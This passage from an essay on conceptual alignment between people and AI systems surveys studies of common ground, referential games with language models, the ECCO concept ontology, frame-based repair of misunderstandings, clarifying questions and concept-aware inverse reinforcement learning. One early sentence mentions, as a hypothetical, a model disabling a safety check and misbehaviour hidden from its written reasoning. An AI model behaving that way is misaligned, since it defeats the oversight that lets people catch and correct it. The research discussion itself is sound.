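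For language models, the evidence is less direct. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Researchers can therefore trace the same behaviour through two sets of parts with different names, and sparsity alone gives them no reason to prefer one.

With the landing light, people have two good ways to describe a single mechanism. That is different from a model doing the same thing in several ways at once. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, so it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. One complete explanation could include every path.

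How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to predict what a model will do and show people how to change it. Some current work follows that approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has turned from breaking models down completely towards uses such as catching misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning. Someone investigating why a model disabled a safety check can use any explanation that correctly predicts when it will do so again. But two explanations that give the same predictions for every case so far may give different ones for the next, so the investigator needs to find and test a case where their predictions differ.

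## What the difference means for people working with AI

Most people who work with an AI system learn how it understands a word from what it does with the word, not by looking at its neurons. Suppose the director of a science camp asks an AI assistant to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The assistant adds bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons, but the director wanted less text and a few bold shapes that a child could make out from across a room. The director can't use the poster, even though both are sensible ways to appeal to a five-year-old.

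*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) uses a poster like this to illustrate conceptual misalignment, a task-relevant difference in how two partners understand the same word or request. The assistant got no facts wrong, and a more capable one might have drawn better cartoons without resolving the misalignment.

### Common ground

Designers and their clients have the same problem and usually solve it by talking. The best-known theory of how they do this comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues. It centers on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners in a task share and know they share. For example, the director and a designer might both know that the poster will hang in a long corridor. If the director doesn't realize that the designer knows this, the director can't count on the designer to understand "readable" as "readable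 from a distance".

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) explains how partners build common ground. One of them says something, and the other accepts it, asks about it, or shows by their next move that they have understood. Clark and Susan Brennan called this process grounding. Partners continue until they understand each other well enough for their purpose, so two people carrying a wardrobe downstairs check more often than two people discussing the weather. They also try to keep their combined effort low. Offering a rough description and correcting it is often easier than composing a perfect one.

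The director and the assistant share an understanding of which poster they are discussing and who it is for, but not of what "appealing" covers.

### What users expect of a classifier

Users may also wrongly expect an image classifier to sort pictures much as they would themselves, as Mueller proposes in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020). He supports this by comparing 23 findings about how people classify images with the behaviour of classifiers from companies such as Google, IBM and Amazon.

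One clear example is how specific a label is. The standard ImageNet label set has more than 100 breeds of dog but no class for "dog", so a classifier trained on it has to name a breed even for a mongrel. If a friend looked at the same photograph and said "Chesapeake Bay retriever", you would assume they could recognize the breed, because otherwise they would just have said "dog". The classifier didn't have that option, so its precise answer may not mean it can recognize the breed. Classifiers trained on several levels of category sometimes gave labels that were too general. A common label for a noisy picture of a hammer was "product" or "metal".

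These comparisons show that classifiers' categories differ from people's, but they don't show what users expect. Mueller calls the idea a hypothesis and doesn't measure users' expectations. A direct test would be to have people predict how a classifier will label new pictures, then check whether their wrong predictions match the labels a person would give.

Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people made less effort to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. A user who expects an AI to have human-like categories might therefore give up quickly when its categories turn out to be different.

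Mueller suggests changing the system, the way people interact with it, or the training users receive. The training would show users where the system fails as well as what it can do. For example, people can often recognize a person in a blurred picture when a classifier may not. A user who knows this can avoid relying on the classifier for blurred pictures.

### Building common ground with a model

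Partners who start with different assumptions might still learn each other's meanings as they work. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of baskets, chosen because they had no obvious names. A director described 12 baskets in order by text message. A matcher, who had the same 12 pictures and four others, tried to put the 12 in that order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in different orders. The AI model was GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off to keep replies quick.

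| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | about 80% | +4.0 |
| Person | Model | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Model | Person | 17 | about 85% | −15.3 |
| Model | Model | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |

Only the human pairs improved, and they used fewer words as they did. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent". Brennan and Clark call this kind of agreement a conceptual pact, a temporary way of seeing something that two partners settle on.

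Zeng and colleagues also measured how much of each description came from the previous round:

overlap = (words repeated from the last description) / (words in the new description)

If a director writes "grey basket like a scary rodent" and then "scary rodent", both words of the second description appear in the first, so the overlap is 1. But pairs of models also had an overlap of at least 0.6, because they kept repeating long descriptions. Overlap is therefore evidence of a pact only if the descriptions also get shorter.

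Differences in concepts don't account for all of the steep drop for people matched with a model director. After the first round, the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would confuse any partner. When the researchers gave pairs of models more time to reason, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100%, with no steady trend. They ran each of these tests no more than twice and only with pairs of models, so the results can't show whether more reasoning would help a human partner. Newer models may also do better.

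Other studies disagree about how well pairs of models do. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), their accuracy rose to the maximum, and models told to shorten their descriptions did so without becoming less accurate. But two copies of a model may use the same words because they had the same training. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) recommends a control that removes only the partners' shared history, and concludes that models can succeed at these games without forming pacts with a particular partner.

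Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older model. One partner could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the other had to build it from a set of 24. Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the partner giving instructions could also see the other's work. The pairs did not get better with practice, though the same four pieces were used repeatedly.

The chat logs show some possible reasons. When one person asked whether they had placed a piece correctly, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another person had to tell it to rotate the same piece in two consecutive puzzles. People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them, for instance by using the identification numbers it gave the pieces. These results are early, with only ten people in each version of the experiment, but they suggest that showing both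 partners the work can help even when they don't develop a shared vocabulary.

### A system built around human concepts

Engineers could also give a system more human-like concepts before it starts working with a person. Lynn and colleagues designed ECCO (Embodied Common Concept Ontology), the system that compared "between" with "beside", to do this for an uncrewed aircraft that works with a human pilot. An ontology here is a structured store of concepts.

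Each concept in ECCO is a type, a kind of data that a program can copy, change and combine. Types have parts and attributes, which are also types. A formation, for example, has several aircraft as parts. The angles and distances between them are probability distributions, each with a mean and a variance.

To see how ECCO could calculate a scene's fit to a concept, suppose the distributions are bell-shaped and a perfect match scores 1. For an aircraft at angle a and distance r from the leader,

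fit = exp[−(a − mₐ)² / (2sₐ²)] × exp[−(r − mᵣ)² / (2sᵣ²)]

Here each m is a mean and each s is a standard deviation, the square root of the variance. In an echelon, the aircraft fly in a diagonal line. In this example, the second aircraft is typically 45 degrees from the line behind the leader's tail and two wingspans away, with standard deviations of 10 degrees and half a wingspan. An aircraft at 55 degrees and 2.5 wingspans then has a fit of exp(−0.5) × exp(−0.5), or 0.37. In a wall formation, where the aircraft fly side by side, the typical angle is 90 degrees. With the other numbers unchanged, the same aircraft has a fit of about 0.001, so ECCO would choose "echelon".

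If no existing type fits a scene well, ECCO is designed to create a new one. Lynn and colleagues describe several drones arranged around a building. This scene shares some parts with "wall formation", which involves several aircraft, and others with "above", which involves a point of interest. ECCO combines these parts, adds the angles and distances it has observed, and prompts the pilot for a name, which in this case is "surround". But a single scene shows only one set of positions, so ECCO needs information about how much the positions can vary before it can determine whether the next arrangement also counts as surrounding.

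When two concepts fit a scene equally well, ECCO can settle what to call it by adopting the pilot's word, but this doesn't establish that they share a concept. If the pilot counts anything within 50 metres as "beside" and ECCO's distribution covers only 20 metres, they may agree about one aircraft but disagree about another.

Lynn and colleagues evaluated a prototype, ECCO, in one simulated scenario, which tested whether the meaning of "near" changed with the mission. Government stakeholders and experts in computer science, cognitive linguistics and human factors judged ECCO. A user typed a question about whether the aircraft was near one of three targets, and ECCO answered correctly for each mission objective. Lynn and colleagues concluded that ECCO had established common ground with the user and maintained it as the objective changed.

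The evaluation shows much less than that. Lynn and colleagues do not report how many experts took part or how they scored ECCO, and they did not compare it with a simpler system or measure whether pilots worked faster or made fewer mistakes. The mission objectives already contained the critical distances, so a short conventional program could have given the same answers. The scenario also didn't test whether a pilot and ECCO could agree on a new concept or resolve a tie between two old ones.

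People also have to write ECCO's distributions before any pilot uses them. Whoever defines "between" chooses its typical angles and how far they can vary, much as a developer chooses a label set. ECCO can adjust a distribution when the mission changes, but only if someone has programmed a connection between the mission and the distribution. Lynn and colleagues also accept that more natural terms bring extra ambiguity, which the partners have to negotiate.

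### Repairing the poster

Subramonyam and colleagues concentrate on this negotiation. In their account, each partner interprets a request through a frame, a temporary set of ideas about what matters for the task. They break it into parts, so that two partners can find where their frames differ:

Δ = (Δ_A, Δ_V, Δ_R, Δ_C, Δ_O, Δ_W, Δ_CF)

Each entry stands for a difference in one part of the frame. The table applies these differences to the camp poster, with some details added for illustration.

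| Part of the frame | Director | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (A) | The amount of text matters | Considers only colour, lettering and pictures |
| Values (V) | Pictures should be bold shapes | Pictures should be cartoons |
| Relations (R) | Larger letters require fewer words | Changes letter size without cutting words |
| Constraints (C) | A child must be able to read it across a hall | No minimum letter size |
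| Preferred direction (O) | Simpler | More playful |
| Priorities (W) | Readability over novelty | Novelty over readability |
| Broader framing (CF) | A display in a children's museum | A birthday invitation |

The formula lists differences rather than giving a single distance, so it can't show whether one misunderstanding is larger than another. Subramonyam and colleagues care more about which differences matter. The partners don't need identical frames, only frames similar enough for the task. A disagreement about the shade of blue may not matter, but one about the amount of text makes the poster useless.

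*Alignment Games* lists 34 "moves" that partners use to repair these differences, and sorts them into three groups. Some change the information the assistant has, such as telling it that the poster will hang across a school hallway. Others change how it reasons, such as asking it to imagine a child looking at the poster from across the hallway. The rest change the frame directly, such as putting readability ahead of novelty. An alignment game is a series of these moves and the responses to them.

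The director's most natural response might be "make it less childish", but the assistant could then tone down the colours, which were fine, and leave all the text. If the assistant first listed the attributes it had considered, the director could see that the amount of text wasn't among them and ask for less. Similarly, a teacher might find that quiz questions written by an AI system miss the point of the passage. The system may have treated frequently mentioned names as important, whereas the teacher cares about causes and effects. If the system listed its attributes, the teacher could remove name frequency and give causes more weight.

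Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework from existing research and more than 200 hours of discussion, but have not tested it with users. The quiz example is one of three in which they reinterpret problems reported in studies of earlier systems. They say these examples don't show that the repairs they propose would be the best ones, or even that misaligned concepts caused the problems.

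Another obstacle is technical, because the frame that an assistant displays may not match what controls its output. Subramonyam and colleagues do not assume that it does, and concept-based explanations have the same problem. An assistant could list "amount of text: low" and still produce a crowded poster. A developer could test for a mismatch by changing one entry at a time and checking whether only the matching part of the poster changes.

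### When the assistant asks first

Asking questions before answering is a simpler way to discover a difference, and many assistants now do it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested the effects with 180 people in *Is That Clear?* (2026). Each person received one recommendation for each of three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. One recommendation met all the stated requirements, and the other two each failed to meet one.

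In one scenario, a user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they preferred to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty answer could respect a preference for self-installation but recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
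| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked less. They were no better at judging which answers to trust. They accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones by 24 percentage points, compared with 22 for people who weren't asked questions, so the questions mostly made people more willing to accept any answer. The difference in how often the two groups named the fault was not statistically significant.

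The researchers also compared faults by whether people had already answered a question about the same topic. When they had, they accepted 60% of the faulty answers and named the fault in 23%. When they had not, they accepted 43% and named the fault in 37%. Answering a question about installation, for example, may make the whole subject seem settled.

Part of the effect may come from better answers rather than the questions themselves. Recommendations given after questions matched people's stated preferences, while those given without questions matched a preference chosen at random. Some people in the group without questions may have rejected an answer because they disliked it. The experiment also fixed the share of faulty answers at two-thirds, so it couldn't measure how many errors the questions would prevent in ordinary use.

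People accepted faulty answers at a rate of 0.39 without questions and 0.52 with them, so questions would have to reduce the share of faulty answers by about a quarter (0.39/0.52 = 0.75) just to keep the number of accepted faults the same. This assumes that people would accept faults at the same rates if faults were rarer. These faults may also be relatively easy to spot. In a pilot study with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error.

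### Whether concepts have to come before values

Some researchers argue that shared concepts also matter for value alignment, which means building AI systems that act according to human values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes this person knows about the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

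The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people value from what they do. The usual method assumes that the person understands the situation fully:

P(values | actions) ∝ P(actions | values) × P(values)

Rane and colleagues add the person's understanding of the situation to what the system has to infer:

P(values, understanding | actions) ∝ P(actions | values, understanding) × P(values, understanding)

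They illustrate the difference with Alice, who wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through a building that looks locked but isn't. Suppose an observer sees three trips. On the first two, Alice could reach the bakery only through that building, and she went to the restaurant. On the third, both places were easy to reach, and she chose the bakery. Assume that 95% of the time, she goes to her favourite of the places she thinks she can reach.

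| Alice's favourite | Knows the building is open | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | no | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.950 |
| Restaurant | yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Restaurant | no | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.050 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building uses only the rows marked "yes". If the two favourites were equally likely beforehand, this observer gives the bakery a probability of about 5%. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely gives it 91%. The researchers' simulations showed the same pattern. When the simulated walker didn't notice shortcuts and reached the preferred goal only once in three trips, the standard method gave the wrong goal a high probability, while the expanded method identified the right one.

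The paper also derives a limit on how much worse a system could perform if it ignores the person's understanding:

gap ≤ [γ × M / (1 − γ)²] × D

M is the largest possible reward, D measures how much the person's picture of the task differs from the real task, and γ is the weight on future rewards. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² rises from 90 to 9,900. The potential loss is therefore greatest in tasks where the distant future matters, though this is only an upper limit.

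Rane and colleagues then showed the simulated trips to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70% correctly identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. Their average judgments correlated at 0.97 with the expanded method and at 0.76 with the standard one, though each correlation comes from only four cases. The instructions explained that walkers might not notice the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can take someone's understanding into account when they know it may be limited, but not how often they do so unprompted.

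These results support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Alice and the observer may have the same concept of a building, and Alice may just not know that this one is open. The director and the assistant, by contrast, know the same facts about the poster but disagree about what makes it appealing. The expanded method also infers values and understanding together, so neither has to be settled first.

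*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim, that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. A system can't respect a wish for "privacy" if it has no idea what the person means by the word, but values can also reveal differences between concepts. For example, the director might notice that "appealing" meant less text only after disliking the first poster.

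Ilievski and colleagues set a lower standard for working together. They hold that a system's outputs need to match human concepts, but its process does not. A person can use a classifier that recognizes chairs in an unfamiliar way, as long as it identifies them correctly. They also say that people must be able to assess the outputs and see the reasons for them, which is easier when everyone knows what counts as correct.

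### The case for fixed classes

Fixed classes help most with this kind of checking. Suppose a city uses a classifier to sort photographs of damaged pavement into "safe", "repair" and "urgent", and publishes a definition of each. An inspector can label 1,000 photographs independently and count how many urgent cases the classifier labeled safe. The city can run the same photographs through the next version to see whether it has improved. If the city rejects a resident's complaint, the resident can argue that the hole outside their house meets the definition of "urgent".

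A more flexible system might make better decisions, for example by treating a hole as more urgent near a school or before a frost. But if it calls a hole urgent on one street and a similar hole safe on another, the inspector needs to know which circumstances it considered to judge whether the difference is reasonable or a mistake. An overall accuracy figure can also mislead. If the system is right 98% of the time under one meaning of "urgent" and 80% of the time under another, and uses each equally often, its overall accuracy of 89% understates its accuracy under the first meaning and overstates it under the second.

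A network with fixed classes may still rely on shadows or the colour of the pavement, so fixing the classes doesn't make its reasoning clear. The class definitions can also be unfair. If "urgent" leaves out holes that are dangerous only to wheelchair users, the city will apply the same bad rule to everyone. But people can find and challenge a bad rule more easily if it stays the same long enough for them to collect examples.

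A system can combine the two approaches by letting a meaning vary and recording the version it used. ECCO does this with "near", though its evaluation is thin. Anyone who knows that the task set the limit at 0.9 miles can check whether 0.6 miles counts. The pavement system could likewise record that it had applied the rule for streets near schools. Recording the meaning of "appealing" is harder, because nobody can write down everything that affects it.

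The choice between flexible categories and fixed classes depends partly on whether people can state the relevant circumstances in advance, who sees the result, and what happens if it is wrong. Flexible categories suit design, writing and exploratory searches, where the person who made the request can look at the result and ask for another. Fixed classes are better for safety inspections and decisions about benefits, which affect people who weren't part of the conversation and who may need to appeal.

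Some jobs need both a flexible category and a fixed standard. A camp director could ask an AI assistant to suggest things for the children to stand on in a play, and it could propose crates, benches or chairs to suit the scene. Someone should check each one against a fixed weight limit before a child climbs on it.
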